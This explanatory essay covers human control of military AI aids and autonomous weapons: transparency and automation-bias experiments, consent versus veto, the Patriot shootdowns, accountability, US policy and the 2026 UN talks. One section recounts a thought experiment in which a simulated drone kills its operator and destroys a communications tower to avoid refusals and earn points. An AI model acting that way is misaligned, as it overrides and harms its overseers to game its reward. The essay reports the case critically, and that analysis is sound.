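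The display showed either the agent's basic plan, the plan with its reasoning, or the plan with its reasoning and uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports the averages in the middle columns of this table, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
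|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good from bad from how inclined they are to say yes. If *H* is the share of good recommendations a person accepts and *F* the share of bad ones she accepts, then:

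*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Commander B accepts 90% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones, so her *d′* is zero, which means she can't tell them apart. A negative *c* means a person leans towards agreeing.

The reasoning nearly doubled the students' sensitivity but barely changed their tendency to agree. Adding the uncertainties increased the rejection of bad plans most and roughly halved the tendency to agree. This makes sense because a warning about fog gives the student something specific to check, while an explanation mainly gives reasons in the plan's favour.

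Response time and workload did not rise with the extra information. But even with the fullest display, the students accepted about one bad plan in five. They had a complete alternative ready whenever they rejected Plan A. A captain who rejects a platoon's plan usually has to think of another himself, possibly under fire, so he has a stronger incentive than the students did to accept it.

### More explanation, but not always more caught mistakes

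Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display. People again performed best with the most information, and their workload again did not rise, but they took longer to decide. Students in Mercado's experiment had rated the fuller displays as more usable, whereas in the repeat the uncertainty information lowered the ratings. A commander may therefore make better but slower decisions with the fullest display, and may find it less usable.

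The kind of detail given with a recommendation also matters. In a later RoboLeader experiment, people guided a simulated convoy through a town while watching for threats and answering messages. RoboLeader recommended six route changes per scenario, four of them correct. Some people saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog ahead, and some saw both the reason and the age of the report it was based on.

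People who saw RoboLeader's reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. The benefit disappeared when the display also showed the age of the report. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted or thickened since, and participants may have responded to the ambiguity by trusting RoboLeader.

In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route, and they rejected RoboLeader's recommendations more often, regardless of how much of its reasoning they saw. This suggests giving commanders information about the alternatives as well as the software's explanation of its choice, although rejecting more recommendations helps only when those recommendations are wrong.

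A group at the University of Western Australia has since run larger experiments with a similar task. Students choose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover them. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and conditions such as rain can change the scores. A program called the Recommender suggests a vehicle and is wrong on about a fifth of missions, because it has overlooked one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

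The fuller display shows this calculation as bar graphs. If the Recommender has left out the rain, the rain symbol is on the map but missing from the graph, so anyone who compares the two can find the mistake. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used this task in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In the first, the fuller display raised acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly improve rejection of bad advice in either experiment.

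Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments. Overall, the fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered workload. But accuracy improved because people accepted more good advice, not because they rejected more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree. This differs from Mercado's result, perhaps because the displays added different information. Mercado's fullest display showed what information the agent lacked, while the bar graphs looked equally neat whether the calculation was right or wrong.

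In the 2025 experiments, students could also choose when to see the fuller display. They asked for it on about 41% of missions, although they lost no time by doing so, and more often when a mission looked difficult. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. An optional explanation is therefore a weak safeguard for a commander, particularly when a bad plan looks simple.

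A short statement of confidence doesn't help people find mistakes either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which half of 131 students saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

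In a different task, an aid called Caskade recommended manoeuvring left or right. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people followed correct recommendations 75% of the time and wrong ones 57% of the time. People with the more transparent version followed wrong recommendations more often (61% compared with 51%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Would people do better without a recommendation?

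If a recommendation discourages people from checking, software could show its analysis and leave the choice to the commander. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) with 142 students and the same kind of vehicle task. Each student did one block of missions with recommendations and one without. Some students also saw the software's calculations and had to judge after each mission whether these were accurate.

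Students chose the right vehicle on 85% of missions without recommendations, and the recommendations themselves were right 82.5% of the time. With recommendations, students did better than either, choosing correctly on 89% of missions, so they were not just copying the software. Their correct decisions were also faster, taking 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4.

The recommendations slightly weakened the students' checking. The students judged the accuracy of the calculations correctly 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without one. Removing the recommendation would have made their checking one percentage point more accurate but their decisions four points less accurate.

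These students had up to a minute per mission and only one decision to make at a time. They could also practise checking, because the software was often wrong and they learned after every mission whether they had been right. A commander with several units may go through a whole operation without such feedback.

### Automation bias

People who accept a machine's advice without enough checking show automation bias. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine has given no warning. Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that people tend to ignore contradictory information, or stop looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command, where the situation keeps changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

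*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to study who is most susceptible to automation bias. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

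People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a new system could therefore lead a commander to trust it more before she knows enough to recognise its mistakes, though the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

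Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, but the description of the source affected them more. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public group.

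Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public's greater willingness to switch answers doesn't necessarily show worse judgement about AI.

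The source of the advice made little difference to either group. The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Most of the apparent trust in the AI may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. The practical conclusion for a commander is to learn the task well enough to do it unaided, since she can't judge a recommendation if she is guessing herself.

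### Correcting the wrong subordinate

A commander who knows something has gone wrong may still correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded five simulated aircraft in a naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend their carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Both advisers were programs trained by trial and error, not language models. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision and received a final score after a game of up to seven minutes.

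Neither adviser gave the best possible advice. The defence adviser recommended sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players generally scored higher if they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after a bad game players often delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser because the score came only after a series of decisions. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the players' actions, not from the players' own explanations of the losses. The two tasks also shared the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack may have been keeping aircraft in reserve for the defence. That player would have identified the right problem but chosen a poor solution.

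Either way, an evaluator who counted interventions would have seen attentive commanders responding to failure. To judge whether their responses were good, the players would have needed to see what each decision contributed, which an after-action review is meant to show.

### Consent and veto

Designers can also change what happens when the commander does nothing. Under control by consent, a unit waits for her approval (she is "in the loop"), while under control by veto it goes ahead unless she objects in time (she is "on the loop").

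The choice matters most when a commander is too busy to examine every action her units propose. Suppose they propose 100, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. She has time to examine 60 of them, 54 good and 6 bad, and she judges all 60 correctly.

| Control | Good actions carried out | Good actions lost | Bad actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 0 | 4 |

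Switching from consent to veto gains 36 good actions and lets through 4 bad ones. It is worthwhile if a bad action does less than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. More generally, if a proportion *p* of the actions she can't examine are good, the break-even ratio is:

*p / (1 − p)*

If 99% of an AI subordinate's actions are good, the ratio of good to bad actions rises to 99 to 1. Better software therefore strengthens the case for letting the subordinate act unless the commander vetoes it, but the choice also depends on the action. A drone that photographs the wrong roof wastes a few minutes of battery, so a veto is enough. If it fires at the wrong roof, the harm could be thousands of times greater than the benefit of one correct shot. A commander could sensibly keep a veto over the drone's photography and require approval before it fires.

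The example makes both arrangements look better than they are because it assumes perfect judgement. A commander who has to approve 100 actions may start approving them without looking, and consent then offers little more protection than a veto. A veto also needs a realistic time limit. If six units act at once, each action takes 8 seconds to assess and the limit is 30 seconds, she can assess only three actions before time runs out, and the other three go ahead unchecked.

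Commanders may also feel less pressure to prevent a bad action when they can veto it than when they must approve it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same, and letting a bad action proceed under a veto is inaction. None of these experiments tested whether commanders feel this difference.

The automatic firing in Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out experiment was a form of veto, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it. Too few people used it for the experiment to show whether they would have made better decisions if the system had needed their consent before firing.

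### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its three case studies of automation bias.

The British Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

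The crew's consent therefore did not prevent the mistake. Of the four outcomes, this was accepting bad behaviour, but automation bias explains only part of it. The investigators also pointed to overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, and missing communications equipment that would have given the battery a fuller picture. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats instead of false alarms. A careful crew with the same information might also have fired.

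In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force was more critical of how the Army used Patriot. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to consider each target. In this war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to result in Patriot mistaking an aircraft for a missile. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

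More human control would not have helped every crew. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, an even worse outcome than in the Patriot cases. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

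The laboratory results are hard to apply to such crews because real equipment makes mistakes less often. The Recommender was wrong on about one mission in five, so students had reason to stay alert, while real equipment may work correctly for months. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trained crew knows its equipment much better than a student who learned the task an hour ago, but may have seen it make far fewer mistakes. The students' 81% or 67% is therefore not an estimate of the share of errors a real crew would catch.

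### The drone that did not attack its operator

In the best-known story about an AI subordinate and its commander, the AI refuses correction. In May 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that was tasked with destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator to approve each attack. Because the drone earned points for destroying sites, it killed the operator who was withholding approval. When its designers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

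Many news outlets reported this as the result of a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it, although he considered the outcome plausible.

As a thought experiment, the story illustrates a reasonable point about consent. If a system's score counts only destroyed targets, an operator's refusal prevents it from scoring higher. The designers in the story forbid one way of avoiding refusals but leave the score unchanged, so the drone finds another. A better design would ensure that the drone gains nothing by avoiding a refusal. But the story is not evidence of how likely a real system is to behave this way.

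There is much more evidence of people accepting AI recommendations they should refuse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much. The operator in Hamilton's story recognised which attacks to forbid, but students with the basic display in Mercado's experiment accepted 45% of the bad plans, even though they were free to choose the other plan.

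## Human judgement and responsibility when orders are delegated

An officer is responsible for the results when she approves a bad plan or gives a loose order that her units carry out badly. Armies have long accepted this when the units are people. Miller points out that people have tried for millennia to get good results from others without directing every step.

A captain who orders a lieutenant to take a hill doesn't decide which soldier goes first or where each one takes cover. The captain is still in charge, because he sets the limits of the task, can change or cancel the order, and answers for the result. None of this seems to require the subordinate to be human, so a commander who can set limits for a drone, cancel its task and answer for what it does is in charge of it in much the same sense. On this view, people who want a human to approve every action of a machine are asking for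 more control than a captain has over his soldiers.

The argument is convincing for a drone that takes photographs. It is weaker when the units use force, because an army relies on the lieutenant's conscience and his fear of a court martial, as well as the captain's orders, to prevent a crime.

### Where the comparison with soldiers breaks down

If a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, a court can try him. It can also try his commander, if the commander should have known what was happening and did nothing. If a robot shoots the prisoner, no court can punish it, and the threat of punishment would not have restrained it. The commander may have given a lawful order, and the programmers may have been unable to foresee the situation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a serious harm that seems to be nobody's fault.

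Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign group's statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, welcomed a draft rule that people cannot transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. The rule does not specify which person is to blame. A state may owe compensation for what its forces do, but that obligation does not establish what an individual officer must check.

Soldiers also have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they don't always do so. Of the eight Norwegian squad leaders whose superiors ordered them to attack what turned out to be a refugee camp, only two refused. Software could do better in simple cases. If someone has marked a hospital as off limits, a drone won't attack it out of anger or exhaustion. But if families moved into a school this morning and nobody has updated the map, the drone would have to recognise by itself that the order had become unlawful.

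Copies of the same program also tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine that a commander has forty drones, and that each has a 1% chance of mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one drone gets it wrong is:

*1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33*

If the drones make mistakes independently, usually only one would be wrong at a time, and the other thirty-nine would give her a reason to doubt it. If the mistake comes from a flaw that all forty share, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all forty attack. The average number of mistakes is 0.4 in both cases, but she might be able to stop one drone and is very unlikely to stop forty. Soldiers share training and can panic together, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either. An advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair every drone once somebody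 has found the flaw.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Setting limits and accepting the blame may therefore not be enough. Campaigners and diplomats often say that weapons need "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people control their own actions.

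- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the unit or approve its actions, so a unit could act alone and still be under meaningful human control. Having a person at the joystick does not guarantee such control.

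A captain might use software like that in Full Spectrum Command to order a platoon of robots to clear a school. He wants to remove the enemy, avoid hurting civilians and preserve his own units. The software abandons the task if losses are heavy, but a fixed drill that begins with a grenade doesn't change when there are children's voices behind the door. In that case the platoon fails the tracking condition, because it throws the grenade even if the captain would never have wanted it to.

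The tracing condition is harder to judge. The captain chose the school, but he never saw the 20 or so tasks between his order and the grenade. The programmers wrote those tasks but knew nothing about this school. If the condition requires one person to understand both, there may be nobody who meets it. Training could help, since a captain who has watched the platoon clear fifty buildings, some with civilians inside, has a much better idea of what he is ordering. The game's developers removed awkward explanations from the after-action review, which would make his understanding worse.

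Suppose an operator steers a single armed robot towards the same school. Its movements are easy to trace to her, and she can stop if she hears the children. But she can respond only to what the camera, microphone and radio link pass on in time. If the robot's automatic shooting stays on while she drives, it might fire without her deciding to. Steering the robot directly can therefore satisfy both conditions for its movements without satisfying either for its shooting.

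The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons should prevail. The designers might forbid the robots to enter any school, while the commander knows that a particular school is empty and that an enemy is firing from its roof. A system that follows the designers ignores her reasons, but if it always follows the commander, it offers no protection from one who wants to do something terrible.

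Testers can make progress without settling that question. They could put children in a simulated room, run the assault again and see whether the platoon still throws the grenade. Debrief used a similar method when it reran a simulated pilot's decision without one of the facts behind it. Such tests can find reasons that the software ignores, but only reasons that the testers think to check.

### The moral crumple zone

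People can also blame the wrong person for an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in highly automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

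Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes how aviation law contributes to the problem. Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout.

A commander with forty drones could be in a worse position than a pilot, who has only one aircraft to watch. If one of the drones hits a bus, the log might correctly show that she had a veto and didn't use it. But an inquiry that considered only that fact would overlook that she had thirty-nine other drones to watch at the time.

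Armies have good reason to hold commanders responsible for what their units do, because an officer who knows she will answer for her units is more likely to train with them, check them and refuse tasks they can't do. She would have less reason to take care if she could blame the software. But this argument works only if she has the power to take such care. In Miller's account of delegation, the supervisor has authority in proportion to her responsibility. An officer who can't test a system, limit it or refuse to use it lacks that authority, and punishing her won't make the system safer.

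Operators also make real mistakes. In the Air France accident, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew then put a flyable aircraft into a stall. Confusing automation and gaps in training contributed, but so did the pilots' errors. Treating every blamed operator as a moral crumple zone would excuse too much. A fairer test is whether a competent person with the same information and time could have prevented the harm.

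The person closest to an accident does not always take all the blame. The British investigation of the 2003 Tornado shootdown looked well beyond the Patriot crew. Investigators of a drone accident could do the same if the log recorded what the commander could see, how many other decisions were waiting and how long she had to decide.

### The right to take over

Designers can give a commander the right to take over any unit at any time. She has real control only if she can notice the problem, find the unit and act before it does harm, and with many units she may not have time.

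If each of the forty drones shows its target for ten seconds before firing, and the commander spends two seconds on each drone, she needs 80 seconds to look at them all. She has a one in eight chance (10/80) of looking at a particular drone during its ten seconds, and even then she might look just as it fires. With four drones, she could look at them all in eight seconds, so she would see every target with at least two seconds left to act, though that may still be too little time to recognise a bus.

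Software that has mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle won't alert the commander to the mistake, though a separate program with different training might. She could also have a button that stops all forty drones at once, which is the best way to deal with a flaw they all share. But she would hesitate to press it over a doubt about one drone, especially if soldiers on the ground depended on the others for protection.

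The right to take direct control of units gives a commander real control when she has only a few slow units or can reverse their actions. When forty drones can fire within seconds, she can usually intervene only in time to prevent the next attack.

### Areas, targets and time limits

A commander who can't judge each attack as it happens can exercise her judgement beforehand by limiting where the units may act, what they may attack and for how long. In the 2023 UN discussions, government experts supported limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

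*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that, in a 2026 test, a real Swedish drone chose a target by itself and bombed it successfully, relying on a map that a human had drawn. The human exercised judgement by marking the area within which the software chose its target.

How much a commander decides depends on what is in the area she marks for the drone. If she draws a line around a field containing only one tank, she has practically chosen the target, but if she draws it around a district of a town, she has left most of the decision to the drone.

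A judgement made in advance also goes out of date. Suppose an average of one civilian vehicle an hour enters the area, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is:

*1 − e⁻ᵗ*

That gives 15% for ten minutes and 86% for two hours. If an area twice as large has twice the traffic, the ten-minute figure rises to 28%. Small areas and short time limits therefore help keep the commander's picture of the area accurate and give the drone less to choose from.

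The type of target matters for the same reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military whenever the drone finds it, though its crew may be trying to surrender, whereas a lorry is a lawful target only because of how the enemy is using it, which can change within minutes. The ICRC's limits would rule out using autonomous weapons to clear a school, because the order involves attacking people inside a building that is not military by nature.

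The commander can also postpone part of the decision. For example, she could let the drones fly to the area under a prepared plan, then make them wait for a go code before they attack. She would decide with more recent information, but the target might leave while the drones waited.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons allows people to exercise judgement in advance. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

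The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

The directive uses "semi-autonomous" more narrowly than simulation engineers do. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage them without further human action. A platoon of armed robots that picked its own targets while clearing a building would count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the weapons are in use.

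A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems. The disagreement centres on the word "appropriate". No fixed number of seconds for human review would suit both a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone searching a town. But an operator whose superiors give her too many drones can't cite any figure in the directive to support her objection.

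According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. CSIS wants the new definition to treat the whole kill chain, the process of finding and attacking a target, as a weapon system. The definition would then cover software that chooses targets for other weapons, even if it never fires anything itself.

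### The Geneva decision of November 2026

International rules are less developed. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report that describes lethal autonomous weapons and calls for control and human judgement. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", suggests that the states may still disagree.

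GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the final session that if officers have identified a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. But if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon still fits the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a drone that picks any tank inside an area is choosing its own target, even if a human drew the area.

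The group agreed less on what human control requires. The ICRC supported a draft paragraph with four measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. Panama later regretted that the final report lacked such practical guidance. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down", but notes that a record number of states now support negotiations on binding rules.

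States said what they wanted next at a preparatory meeting a week later. This table is based on the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and, for Turkey, on its statement at the experts' final session.

| State | What it wanted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a new protocol | Differing national interpretations could undermine international law |
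| Switzerland | A legally binding instrument, possibly with some non-binding parts | More discussion alone would not match the urgency |
| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate | States have discussed the subject for more than a decade |
| India | More time for discussion, including of national practice | States face different security situations |
| United States | More expert work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges | Difficult legal and technical questions remain |
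| Russia | Continued discussions, without new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own methods of control |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding instrument | Talks work best by consensus and should identify where states agree |

Before the main conference in November, seven countries proposed negotiations on new rules: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. In the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates told him about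 closed meetings.

The final decision of the UN talks on AI weapons is to draft an instrument by consensus by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that states did not commit to binding rules. They haven't agreed whether the instrument will be law or what it should prohibit. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay.

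Both sides accept that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it gives commanders enough guidance. For instance, the law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians but sets no limit on how many armed drones one person may supervise. Without common rules, each state will decide for itself what counts as sufficient control. Opponents of new rules can reply that a rule written now might soon be out of date, and Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

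There is also disagreement about where to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek rules outside the convention, where one country can't block them. South Africa and South Korea had warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty agreed elsewhere could be stricter, but it might not include the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

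The experts also left open whether a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, a question on which France wanted further work. If a drone can extend the area a commander set for it in advance, or stay active past its time limit, those limits no longer guarantee that it acts within her judgement.
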